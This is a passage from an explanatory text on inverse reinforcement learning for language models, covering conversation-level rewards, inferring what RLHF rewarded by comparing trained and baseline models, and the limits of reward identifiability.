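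These instructions describe tasks, whereas a stated norm leaves open whether people follow it and whether anyone minds when they don't. A "No talking" sign, for example, shows only that someone wants people to be quiet. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to supply prior beliefs about which norms exist. Those beliefs would narrow the candidates, and behaviour would show which norms people follow.

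### Does a language model have the memory it needs?

A language model writes a reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If we treat this as an MDP, the state is the whole conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that conversation plus the new token.

A Markov reward can encode rules that span a conversation if the state includes all the earlier messages. Suppose a user says, "Don't tell my sister about my diagnosis," and the sister joins the conversation forty messages later. The reward can penalise mentioning the diagnosis because the request is still part of the state. It can't do this if the request is lost when the system drops or summarises old messages, or if the user made the request by phone.

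Arnold and colleagues' other objection still applies, because a state that contains the whole history never recurs. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> texts of twenty tokens, so a program can't learn a separate reward for each. It has to recognise that "don't tell my sister" and "please keep this from Anna" impose the same duty if Anna is the sister. Neural networks can learn such similarities from data, but they won't necessarily group conversations by what matters morally.

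### Inferring what training rewarded

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models to find out what the models learned in training. Many models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are predicted to prefer. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of this learned reward as a key limitation and IRL as a useful way to analyse it.

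*IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model after RLHF, $\pi_E$, with a baseline model, $\pi_0$. It assumes that training made replies more or less likely according to their reward. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, this gives

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all replies to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ directly, because there are too many possible replies. The method instead mixes one reply from the trained model with several from the baseline and trains a reward function to pick out the trained model's reply. $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out.

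Suppose training raised the frequency of a flattering reply to a question from 20% to 60% and lowered that of a blunt reply from 80% to 40%. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.69, so the flattering reply must have a reward 1.79 higher. Rewards of 1.10 and −0.69 fit, but so do 101.10 and 99.31, because adding the same constant to both preserves the difference. The comparison therefore shows which reply training favoured, and by how much, but not whether either was good compared with replies to other questions. When each whole reply gets a single reward, this freedom to add a constant for each question is all that remains of potential shaping. If the reward is spread over tokens, ordinary shaping is possible again.

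*IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) calls this a central limitation of IRL and claims to reduce it by building failures into the learning objective. Difficult examples could rule out reward functions that happen to fit the easy ones. But even difficult comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't detect a constant added to every reply's reward.

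Even a reward function that predicts every reply leaves the shopkeeper's question open. A model that always refuses to reveal a patient's diagnosis might have learned to protect privacy, to avoid whatever its trainers penalised, or to refuse whenever a medical word appears. As with the customer, testing the model in new situations can distinguish between some of these possibilities. Asking the model for its reasons is easy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites potential transparency through natural language as one attraction of studying such models. But training shapes a model's explanations as well as its actions, so the explanations also need interpreting.
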